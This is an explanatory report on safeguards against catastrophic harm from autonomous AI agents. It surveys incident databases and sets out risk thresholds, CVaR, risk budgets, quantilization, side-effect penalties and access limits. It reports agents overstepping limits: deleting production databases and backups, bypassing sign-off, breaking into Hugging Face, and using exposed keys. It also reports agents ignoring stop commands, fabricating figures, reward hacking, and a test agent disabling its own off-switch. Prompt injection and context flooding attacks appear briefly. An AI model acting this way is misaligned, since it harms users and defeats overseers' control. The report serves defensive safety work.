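# Safeguards against catastrophic harm from autonomous AI systems in everyday use

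## Which AI systems are meant, and how could they cause a catastrophe?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text for someone to read. An action is a step that has an effect outside the model, such as a command, payment, message or movement. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an agent as a system that takes in information about its surroundings, reasons over it with some autonomy, and acts toward goals a user has set.

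Companies now sell AI agents for everyday jobs. An assistant with access to someone's email and payment card answers messages and orders groceries. A coding agent writes software and runs it, often on a machine that also holds the passwords to a company's live systems. A browser agent clicks through websites as its owner would. Driverless taxis and household robots also count, though they act by moving and their software may have little in common with a language model. A safeguard is any measure that makes such a system less likely to do harm or limits how much harm it does.

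### How an agent works

At the centre of most software agents sits a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. By itself it can't send a letter or move money. An ordinary computer program wrapped around the model does that, in a loop:

1. The program hands the model the user's request, together with a list of tools: short descriptions of what the program can do on demand, such as search the mailbox, run a command or open a web page.
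2. The model produces a proposed action in a fixed format that the program can read.
3. The program carries out the action. For this it uses credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and stored card details that prove to other computers that it acts for the user.
4. The result comes back, usually as text. The program adds it to the model's input, and the model proposes the next action.
5. The loop ends when the model reports that the task is done, or when somebody or something stops it. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that the program feeds into later sessions.

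Most safeguards fit somewhere in this loop. Before the program carries out a proposed action, a developer can require a person's approval or a runtime check, which is an automatic test of the action. The developer can also run the whole loop inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach.

An agent's maximum loss is the largest harm it could do, deliberately or by mistake, with the access its credentials give it. An agent that can only read a calendar, for example, can't empty a bank account. This is the reason for the rule of least privilege, which security engineers apply to both people and programs. Under this rule, an agent gets only the access its current task needs.

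In a self-driving taxi or a robot, sensors supply the input and motors carry out the actions. This cycle repeats many times a second, so nobody can approve each action.

An agent's autonomy is, in practice, how much it does between one moment of human involvement and the next. Wang and colleagues stress that the people who deploy an agent choose this amount. The same model can ask before every command or report back only when it has finished. With more autonomy, a mistake in step three can affect steps four to forty before anyone checks. Connection adds reach, which is the number of accounts, machines and people that one action can affect. A very autonomous agent on a sealed computer can ruin only what is on that computer, but the same agent with an administrator's password for a hospital network could damage systems across the hospital.

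Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, base their advice on where people deploy an agent, what it can affect and what it has permission to do, because researchers still understand a model's own capabilities and tendencies poorly, while an operator can change its permissions right away. Reducing autonomy does not rule out failure. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both low autonomy (453 incidents) and high autonomy (242). The failures took different forms at high autonomy, where they included harm to people who had never used the agent and damage that nobody could undo.

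### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophic outcome, as the term is used here, is harm on the scale of many deaths or billions of dollars, or harm to society that nobody can undo. California has written a nearby threshold into law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the statute. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

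- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The law's numerical thresholds are a sensible minimum, but its list of conduct is much too narrow for this report. If a coding agent wiped a payment company's records by mistake and a billion dollars went missing, the case might well fall outside the definition, because that is hardly theft and it's a stretch to call it a cyberattack or an evasion of control. Most failures of a driverless taxi might also fall outside it, because the law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It is also unclear whether "a single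 incident" covers one fault that costs a million households two thousand dollars each.

Stix and colleagues add a second dimension, persistence, which is how hard a harm is to interrupt once it has begun. They call events that are easy to contain "deviations", even if they are annoying. More serious events do great damage and can be contained only with great difficulty, and the most extreme is human extinction. By this measure, nearly all the everyday agent failures in the public record are deviations.

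### Four sources of harm

Harm can start with misuse, prompt injection, overreach or error. The difference matters because a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent another.

In misuse, the person directing the agent intends the harm. *AI agent systems*, a page in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of AI failures, lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-linked group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of its intrusions.

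In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material an agent reads to change what the agent does. This works because, in step 4 of the loop, the user's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text through the same channel, and the model can't reliably tell them apart. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies this as a demonstration because no customer losses were documented. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case from May 2026 in which a user of the social network X reportedly took real money, using a message in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens.

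Overreach is an action beyond what the user or operator authorised, taken without an attacker's instruction. Wang and colleagues report that when a journalist asked OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs nearby, it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. The boundary of this category is unclear. Mint recounts that Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and gave the buyer his pickup address. The reviewer realised only afterwards that he had chosen "Always" on a permission prompt, so he had formally authorised this without understanding what he was authorising.

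An AI system can cause harm through a simple error, without an attacker or an ambitious reading of its task. In July 2026 a software engineer asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for sample data for local testing. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent ran the tests, and its clean-up afterwards emptied a table in his live database because the address in the test settings pointed there. Another example is a driverless Waymo taxi that reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio in April 2026 and was swept away.

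Training a model to refuse criminal requests helps prevent misuse, but not accidents like that of the engineer with the wrong database address. Tests have also focused on attacks rather than accidents. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a test suite for agents, hide an attacker's instruction in something a tool returns. Their registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which actually harmed someone.

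### How a small fault grows large

A small fault, such as one that results in a dozen unwanted eggs or one lost database, becomes a catastrophe only if some further mechanism turns it into a large one. There are four obvious candidates for that mechanism.

One is repetition, because the same model runs in many places. A small example comes from Lovable, whose agent builds apps for people who don't program. The agent wrote an access check that admitted the people it should have blocked, and Wang and colleagues report that the faulty check went out in more than 170 apps before anyone noticed.

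Suppose a million households each have an agent that can lose them $2,000, and each agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so on a given day. If the failures are independent, about ten households lose money each day, for a total of $20,000, which an insurer can easily cover. Now suppose the failures share one cause, such as a bad update or a web page that every copy reads. The average daily loss is still $20,000, but nothing is lost on most days, and on one day in 100,000 (about once in 270 years) all million households lose money, for a total of $2 billion. When several systems fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The risk from such rare, very large losses is called tail risk, and years of uneventful operation provide almost no evidence about it.

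A single agent can also cause widespread harm if it has access to shared infrastructure. In 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. Wang and colleagues report that it took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent and could not stop it.

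Agents can also do damage too quickly for a person to stop them. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the whole production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with all the backups. A person would need longer than that to read an alert and find the right window. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Even a user who is watching may not be able to stop an agent. When one built on the OpenClaw software began deleting a researcher's emails in February 2026, it continued despite her repeated commands to stop.

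The last mechanism is irreversibility. Noticing a mistake quickly limits the harm only if the mistake can be undone. Google's coding agent Antigravity, while clearing one project's temporary files, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Cryptocurrency transfers and injuries to people usually can't be undone either.

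These mechanisms compound. At PocketOS, the damage happened quickly and the backups were lost too, but only one company was affected. An equally fast and irreversible fault in a model that thousands of companies connect to their databases could affect many of them at once. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) analyse chains of this kind as far as extinction. They do not treat evidence for one link (agents do delete databases) as evidence for the next (the damage spreads faster than people can contain it), and they put no probability on the whole chain.

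### What the records contain in late 2026

Several groups collect reports of AI systems going wrong. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository cover AI of every sort, and so does a monitor that the OECD builds from news articles. Other collections deal mainly with agents. Besides the registry of Kumar and colleagues there is a list by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, called METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute, and The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports its latest figures. The trade publication ITWeb describes a smaller database in Vienna. They count very different things:

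| Collection | Count | What gets in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | about 19,051 | incidents and mere hazards in the news, with articles on one event merged | OECD |
| AIAAIC repository | 2,249 (June 2026) | publicly reported harm or controversy from AI, algorithms or automation | Wang and colleagues |
| AI Incident Database | 1,505 (June 2026) | publicly reported harm or controversy from deployed AI | Wang and colleagues |
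| Agent Incident Registry | 487 (September 2026) | failures and demonstrated weaknesses with an agent-specific mechanism, each with a source and a quotation | Kumar and colleagues |
| METR's list | 44 | agents that took steps clearly against the user's intention | METR |
| Loss of Control Observatory | over 300 in July 2026 alone | reports that users post on X | The News International |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 since 2022 | deletions, intrusions, payments and interference with shutdown by autonomous agents | ITWeb |

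These counts cannot be converted into rates, because nobody publishes the number of tasks that agents carried out. The counts also change for reasons unrelated to danger. The Observatory's July figure was almost double June's, which could mean more misbehaviour, more users or more people posting about it. Atherton added 148 incidents to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026, including 11 about agents and related cyber misuse and 18 about machines in the physical world. He warns that clusters partly reflect what he happened to be researching.

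Kumar and colleagues show how much the choice of sources can change a result. In 336 of their records a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of those, 24 per cent, involved real harm. But much of the registry comes from security researchers who report a weakness before anyone exploits it. The full catalogue has 199 such disclosures, and only 2 involved harm. Without the ten websites that supply the most records, the share involving harm rises from 24 to 40 per cent. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. Public reports also explain little about causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that such reports leave out the agent's reasoning and browsing history, which an investigator would want to see first.

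The records have faults, but in all of them everyday incidents with agents have so far stayed far below catastrophe. The bad cases are deleted databases, outages of hours, thefts of a few hundred thousand dollars and, on the roads, individual deaths. Two entries in Atherton's list complicate this a little. One is an allegation that an AI-enabled targeting system played a part in a deadly American strike on an Iranian school, which is military rather than everyday use. The other is from February 2023, when Google's automatic earthquake alerts reportedly underestimated a major earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. An alert system isn't an agent in the sense used here, and nobody knows how many lives the warnings would have saved, but the case shows how one misjudgement can affect a whole region at once.

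### Early signs, or artefacts of testing?

The incident that has dominated the discussion happened during a cybersecurity evaluation, not in everyday use. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July, and in August it described the agents' actions as an unintended byproduct of their attempts to solve the evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

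Some researchers see this as an early sign of greater harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the same newspaper's summit that such events have so far occurred in cyberspace but "could easily occur in financial markets". Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in Globaia's *Real-world incident record*. She worries that, while these agents made little effort to hide, later ones might. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the break-in, similar cases at Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute's runs of July 2026 as one pattern. On this view, agents already behave this way, and the harm will grow as they become more capable and people give them more access.

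Sceptics answer that tests reveal little about products in ordinary use. To find the worst a model can do, evaluators may switch off the filters that customers would meet, and they set tasks that few customers would, such as breaking into a computer. The results measure capability, but they are weak evidence of how an assistant that books trains with its safeguards on will behave. Industry critics in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) blame many of the incidents on lax security at the companies. A commentator's blog post, AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, goes through several autumn headlines and finds little harm behind each. For instance, a spam filter caught a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. The post also complains, fairly, that nobody reports the days when nothing goes wrong.

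The sceptics are right about frequency. When OpenAI published six more cases in September, reported in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, it warned that they don't show how often its models misbehave. The sceptics' case is weaker if they mean that models behave this way only when someone sets an offensive task with the safeguards off. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It took 24 of its 44 cases from public documents and believes that most of those 24 occurred in real use. None of the 44 involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. One of OpenAI's six cases began with a request for a company's earnings figures. The model searched for exposed access keys, used them without authorisation and, when it still couldn't find the figures, made them up. In another case, which Mint reports,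 an internal OpenAI model researching public statistics got into non-public parts of an Australian government service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The harm was slight in both cases, but the tasks were ordinary and the agents exceeded their limits without any attacker's involvement.

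## What does it mean for a safeguard to take account of risk?

The simplest safeguard is a fixed rule, such as "never delete anything". A developer can write it quickly, and anyone can check afterwards whether the agent followed it. But it stops an agent from clearing out temporary files, which may be the whole job, and doesn't stop it from overwriting the customer list with test data or paying the wrong supplier. Under a risk-based rule, the decision depends on how likely harm is, how severe it would be and whether anyone could undo it. Deleting the only copy of a file would therefore count as much more serious than deleting a file that has a working backup.

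Crude rules of this sort are easy to build. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives each of an agent's tools a risk score of 0, 1 or 4, depending on whether its effects are reversible, whether outsiders would see them and whether it transfers anything of value. The program counts these scores against each possible route to the goal, and the gap between 1 and 4 makes it prefer a short chain of reversible actions to a single irreversible one. A borderline tool gets the higher score, because scoring a tool too high only leads to an extra authorisation. But each score covers a single tool, and the paper acknowledges that harmless tools can be dangerous in combination. For example, reading a private file and then sending an email may leak private information, even though each action is ordinary on its own.

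### When to block an action

Suppose an action brings a benefit worth *b* dollars and has probability *p* of causing a loss of *L* dollars. Doing nothing brings zero. Taking the action brings *b* − *p* × *L* on average, which is worse than zero exactly when

*p* × *L* > *b*, or equivalently *p* > *b* / *L*.

So the rule is to block the action whenever *p* is above *b* / *L*. If the action saves the user $5 but could lose $10,000, the threshold is 5 / 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. A developer could measure a probability of that size by running the same kind of action tens of thousands of times in a sandbox and counting the failures.

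Reversibility enters through *L*. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, prices an action by the loss that remains after every available means of recovery, so that a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract get very different prices. If an agent might delete a table worth $10,000, but restoring it from a backup costs $50, then *L* is $50 and the threshold rises to 1 in 10. (This assumes that the backup survives. At PocketOS the agent deleted the backups too.)

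If the possible loss is $10 billion, the threshold becomes 1 in 2 billion, and nobody can estimate a probability that small for a single action. A runtime check would block the action if it put the risk at 1 in a billion and allow it at 1 in 10 billion. Finding out which estimate was right would take billions of trials of the same kind of action. Even for much more common failures, it is an open question whether a second model's risk scores match real frequencies.

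For catastrophic outcomes, an operator needs to limit *L* as well as estimate *p*. If the agent's credentials give it access to no more than $10,000, the threshold returns to 1 in 2,000.

### Why an average hides the worst cases

The blocking threshold compares averages, and an average can make a dangerous policy look better than a dull one. Consider two ways of running an agent:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
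|---|---|---|
| What happens | loses $1 every time | loses $900 once in 1,000 times, otherwise nothing |
| Average loss | $1 | $0.90 |
| Loss that 99% of runs do not exceed | $1 | $0 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of runs | $1 | $90 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% of runs | $1 | $900 |

By the average, B wins. But take 1,000 runs of B and look at the worst ten: one loses $900 and nine lose nothing, which makes $90 a run. Financial risk managers call this figure the conditional value at risk, or CVaR: the mean loss in the worst cases, where somebody has to choose what fraction counts as "worst". The row above it in the table is the plain value at risk, a single point in the range of losses. *Agentic Trading* (2026) defines CVaR as the expected loss beyond that point. This shorthand works for smooth distributions and breaks on lumpy ones like B, where the point is $0. *Risk-Conditioned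 Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) credits a more general formula to Rockafellar and colleagues (2000). For losses, with α as the worst fraction, it is

CVaR = the smallest value, over all *c*, of *c* + (average of max(loss − *c*, 0)) / α.

For policy B and α = 0.01, the best *c* is 0, and the formula gives 0.90 / 0.01 = $90, as it should.

An operator who cares about disasters would rather limit the $90 CVaR than the $0.90 average. But the operator still needs to know *p*. For any single loss with a probability below 1 per cent, the worst-1% CVaR is 100 times the average loss. A 1 in 2 billion chance of losing $10 billion has an average loss of $5 and a CVaR of $500, both tiny compared with the possible loss.

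*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a measure closely related to CVaR to agents that run on language models. Before each action, the program samples several possible outcomes, scores how bad each would be, and averages the worst of them, giving the most weight to the very worst. It allows the action only if this average fits within what remains of a risk limit for the whole task. In the paper's tests with Llama3-70B, a model from 2024, the program cut the success rate of prompt injections from 45.5 to 13.95 per cent without reducing success on ordinary tasks. When the attacker's instruction was in the user's own request, the rate fell from 87.75 per cent but was still 43.5. These figures measure how often attacks succeeded, so they don't show whether rare, very severe failures became rarer. No practical number of samples would turn up a one-in-a-million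 outcome.

### Small risks add up

If each action has probability *p* of causing a disaster, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at one in a million and *n* at a million, this comes to 63 per cent. A thousand users whose agents each take 100 actions a day reach a million actions in only ten days. The risk of every one of those actions might be well below the blocking threshold.

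This is the reason to set a limit for a whole session. One such limit is a chance constraint, which requires the probability of losing more than some amount δ to stay below ε. An operator might require, for example, that the chance of losing more than $1,000 in a session stay below 1 in 10,000. Unlike the blocking threshold, this constraint applies however large the benefit. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) combines both ideas in one gate for single actions. The agent proceeds only if the expected loss is below a limit and no higher than the loss from holding back, and if the probability of a loss above the limit is also small. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, sensibly points out that the operator has to calibrate ε for each deployment and can't expect the language model to supply it.

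To keep to a session limit, the program needs a way to divide it among actions. The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent. So a session limit of 1 in 10,000, divided evenly over 200 actions, allows each action a 1 in 2 million chance of failure. The program can also divide the limit unevenly by treating it as a risk budget. Each action uses up some of the budget, and when the remainder is too small for the next action, the agent has to stop or ask.

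Separate limits on each step don't achieve the same thing. *G-CARB* (2026) proves that every step of a task can respect a limit of, say, 1 per cent while the task as a whole exceeds it, once the task has at least 100 steps. It also shows that if one in ten sessions would end in harm, and the check can't tell which ones before the last action, it must stop that action in at least 90 per cent of the harmless sessions to get harm down to 1 per cent. Only better evidence about which sessions would end in harm can reduce these unnecessary stops; a cleverer budget can't.

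Mohammadi simulated fifty purchasing agents, each able to place orders of up to $50,000, for a company willing to have $250,000 at risk in total. When a price alert prompted all of them to buy at once, every order was within its own limit, but the company exceeded its total in all 300 runs, with an average of 2.4 times that total at risk. With a thousand agents, it was 48 times. A budget shared by the whole fleet kept every run within the total, but let through only 14 per cent of the orders in the rush. A circuit breaker that stopped the fleet once losses appeared limited the risk less well than the shared budget, and the company ended at 2.2 times its total when the loss figures arrived late.

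The weak spot is the amount charged to the budget for each action. In the simulation, Mohammadi charged the loss that 95 per cent of outcomes don't exceed. For policy B that loss is zero, so an agent could follow policy B for ever without using any of its budget. He also warns that real losses can exceed the budget when losses assumed to be independent share a trigger. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets the charges more carefully. Its gate charges a deliberately high estimate of each action's loss, and if all the estimates really are high enough, the total stays within the budget. The paper rejects the stronger claim that charging for risk must reduce the agent's losses overall. Where an action has no safer substitute, for instance, the agent may refuse the task.

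### Quantilization: choosing a good action instead of the best one

A budget or threshold filters actions that an agent has already picked, but a safeguard can also change how the agent picks them. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such method, quantilization, in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her motivating example, a program that has to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it crashes the market. An agent that searches for the highest-scoring action will sooner or later find one that scores well because the score leaves something out.

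A quantilizer starts from a base distribution *D*, the probabilities with which some trusted source, such as a careful human, would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of *D*, and draws one at random. Ties aside, an action *a* that makes the cut has probability *D*(*a*) / *q*, and every other action has probability zero. So no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under *D*. It follows that for any harm, including one that nobody thought to write into the score,

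expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from *D*.

Suppose an agent has to free up disk space. Of the thousand ways a human administrator might do it, all equally likely, one wipes a shared archive, which frees the most space but costs $10,000. An agent that maximises free space wipes the archive every time, while one that copies the human costs $10 on average. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the hundred ways that free the most space, so it wipes the archive one time in a hundred. Its average cost is $100, which is ten times the human's but a hundredth of the maximiser's.

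The main objection is that it is unclear where a trusted *D* would come from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this problem after comparing the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten one in it. In practice, developers would train a model to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied a related method, in which an agent earns reward but is penalised for straying from such an imitation. In a new situation, a good imitator has never seen what the human does, so it has to give some probability to actions the human would never take. An agent seeking reward can exploit that. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, more training data hardly helps, since simple new situations keep turning up. When they trained an agent against the predictions of a real language model, it did exploit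 this weakness, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run.

The guarantee also weakens over repeated choices. If a harm depends on the combination of ten choices, and the agent quantilizes each one separately with *q* = 0.1, the factor rises from 10 to 10 billion. According to MIRI's page, quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

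Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks in which the agent got a misleading score. In one, a walking robot earned points for leaning forward, and the pure optimiser did so until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the optimiser on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the walking robot task and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. If the people an agent copies are already good at the job, choosing from their highest-scoring behaviour may add little.

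A milder version is in use today. Developers often have a model produce *N* candidates and take the one that a scoring program ranks highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance first rises with *N* and then falls, as selection increasingly favours candidates that the program scores too highly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a softer variant, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each choice. In one setting, the share of tasks completed safely was 43.8 per cent with no selection, 48.7 per cent with the top-scored candidate and 53.0 per cent with the softer draw. Violations fell from 10.3 to 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. The gain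 was much smaller when the disturbance was random noise.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that making an agent optimise less hard is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it weakens the agent's planning on safe tasks as much as on dangerous ones.

### Penalties for side effects

An agent can finish its task and still do damage that the task description didn't mention. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. An action with an unauthorised side effect occurred in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 38.8 per cent of runs with ambiguous instructions. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents solved over 95 per cent of the tasks, but only 37.0 per cent without unintended harm. The benchmark uses tasks chosen because this failure can occur on them, so the 37.0 per cent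 isn't a rate for everyday work.

Nobody can list every side effect in advance. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a way to penalise side effects without a list. A broken vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and a wrecked machine with every goal that needs the machine. So an agent that keeps its ability to pursue many unrelated goals will probably also preserve whatever its owner really cares about. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary. For each goal *i*, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) measures how well the agent could still do on that goal if it took action *a* in situation *s* and pursued the goal from then on. Then

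penalty(*s*, *a*) = the sum over *i* of |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, do nothing)|

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale,

where the scale is the sum of the *Qᵢ* after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

The disk-space agent might have three auxiliary goals: sending invoices, answering customers and printing reports. After doing nothing, it could score 10 on each, so the scale that divides the penalty is 30. Wiping the whole drive gives a task reward of 1 but reduces all three scores to zero, for a penalty of 30. Clearing temporary files gives a reward of 0.8 and lowers one score by 1, for a penalty of 1. With λ = 0.67, the default value Turner and colleagues used, wiping the drive scores 1 − 0.67 × 30/30 = 0.33 and clearing the files scores 0.8 − 0.67 × 1/30 ≈ 0.78, so the agent clears the files.

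The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. It applies to an agent that gets an administrator's password, because the password makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal. It also applies to an agent that avoids being switched off, which is the reason Turner and colleagues gave for counting gains.

The method was tested in five tiny grid worlds. An ordinary agent shoved a crate into a corner, where nobody could get it out, and bumped into a pedestrian. The full version of the method, with randomly generated auxiliary goals and a perfect model of the world to plan with, avoided the side effect in all five worlds. A simpler version, which had no such model, disabled its own off-switch because it compared effects only one step ahead and the shutdown came later. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task.

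Grid worlds are very different from offices. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, name three limits of the original method: someone has to compute the *Q* values, there is no principled way to choose λ, and nothing guarantees how often harm occurs. They replace the *Q* values with scores from a set of overseers, such as smaller models, and adjust λ as the agent works, raising it after each failure and lowering it gradually otherwise. This keeps the long-run rate of failures near a chosen target. The approach is attractive for frequent, minor failures, but it does not protect against a catastrophe, because caution rises only after the failure has happened.

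The most awkward objection is that an agent can get around the penalty by delegating. The review *Low impact agency* (2023) explains that, because the penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, the agent can build a second agent that is free to gain power while the first one's abilities stay much the same. This could happen in ordinary use, since a coding agent can start other agents or leave behind a script that runs every night.

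### When nobody knows the probability

All these calculations depend on an estimated probability, *p*. *Agentic Trading* points out that value at risk and CVaR assume that the distribution of losses stays the same and that the links between losses are known. But an agent's distribution changes whenever its developer updates the model or its owner connects a new account. With prompt injection, *p* also depends on the attacker. If one random email in a million triggers a flaw, an attacker who has found the flaw can trigger it with every email.

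An operator who knows only a range for *p* can use the top of it. If the risk is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000, and the benefit is $5, the cautious rule blocks any action that could lose more than $5,000. Some researchers hope to compute such an upper limit with Bayesian methods. If there is no credible upper limit below 1, the operator has to assume *p* = 1, and an agent that follows the cautious rule for every action could rarely do even routine tasks such as sending an email. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes two bad extremes, which are avoiding all action, which is safe but useless, and simply maximising expected benefit, which accepts a significant probability of bad outcomes.

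Worst-case reasoning makes more sense for deciding what an agent can access than for judging each of its actions. The operator assumes that the agent will one day cause the largest loss it can, and considers whether everyone affected could bear it. If they couldn't, the operator removes access until they could. Within that limit, thresholds and budgets can rely on rough probabilities, because the loss from a wrong estimate is bearable. A shopping agent with a $300 prepaid card can lose $300 of its owner's money, and the owner doesn't need to know how likely that is. With the owner's bank login, the same agent could lose far more. The approach fails for jobs where the maximum loss can't be made small, such as balancing the supply on a power grid. For those jobs, the operator still needs some estimate of the probability of harm, however poor.

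## How far can limits on access cap the damage?

An operator who can't estimate how likely an agent is to fail can still limit how much damage it could do. Suppose an assistant pays a household's bills, which come to about $2,500 a month. Its owner gives it her email password and her bank login, which opens a current account holding $8,000 and a savings account holding $32,000. She also has $60,000 with a broker, and anyone who can read her email can reset the password to that account. If none of the money is refunded, the assistant could lose up to $100,000 of it.

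The owner could instruct the assistant never to spend more than $2,500 a month and never to pay a stranger. It would probably comply most of the time, but the owner's maximum loss would still be $100,000, because the instructions don't remove any of the assistant's access.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

In February 2026, an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, although she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue was director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job was to get AI systems to do what people intend. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she ran the agent, OpenClaw, on a Mac mini and had tried it for weeks on a test inbox. When she moved it to her real inbox, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety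 director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

The real inbox was much larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the program around the model replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue said her instruction got lost in this step. OpenClaw then moved hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed every process.

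Compaction may not be the whole explanation. When Yue asked the agent afterward whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. But her question restated the instruction, so the model could have given this answer even if the original was missing from its context during the deletions. Yue had also removed every line she could find in the agent's files that told it to be proactive, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

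A narrower credential that let the agent read mail but not move or delete it would have protected her in any of these cases. The mail server would have rejected every deletion, whatever the model had forgotten or ignored. The agent tried to fix the problem by writing the rule into its memory file. That makes the rule harder to lose, but it's still text that the model might not follow.

Agents commonly ignore instructions or lose them from their context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 38 of them the agent ignored an instruction that was in its context, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out. An attacker can also cause this loss. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes "context flooding", in which the attacker chats harmlessly until the safety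 rules fall out of the context and then makes the malicious request. The program that runs the agent can prevent this by pinning the rules so that they always stay in the context, but the model may still ignore them.

### Shrinking the maximum loss

The bill-paying assistant needs limits enforced by something other than the model. The table adds them one at a time, assuming that the owner's salary puts $5,000 a month into the current account.

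| Limit added | Maximum loss of money |
|---|---|
| None | $100,000 |
| Separate payment key and mail folder | $100,000, because the laptop still stores the owner's passwords |
| Sandbox | $8,000, plus $5,000 for each month that nobody notices |
| Payment key that expires after an hour | $8,000 if a thief steals the key; no change if the assistant itself is faulty |
| List of five permitted payees | the same sums, but in the hands of companies that can return them |
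| Bank limit of $2,500 a month | $2,500 for each month that nobody notices |
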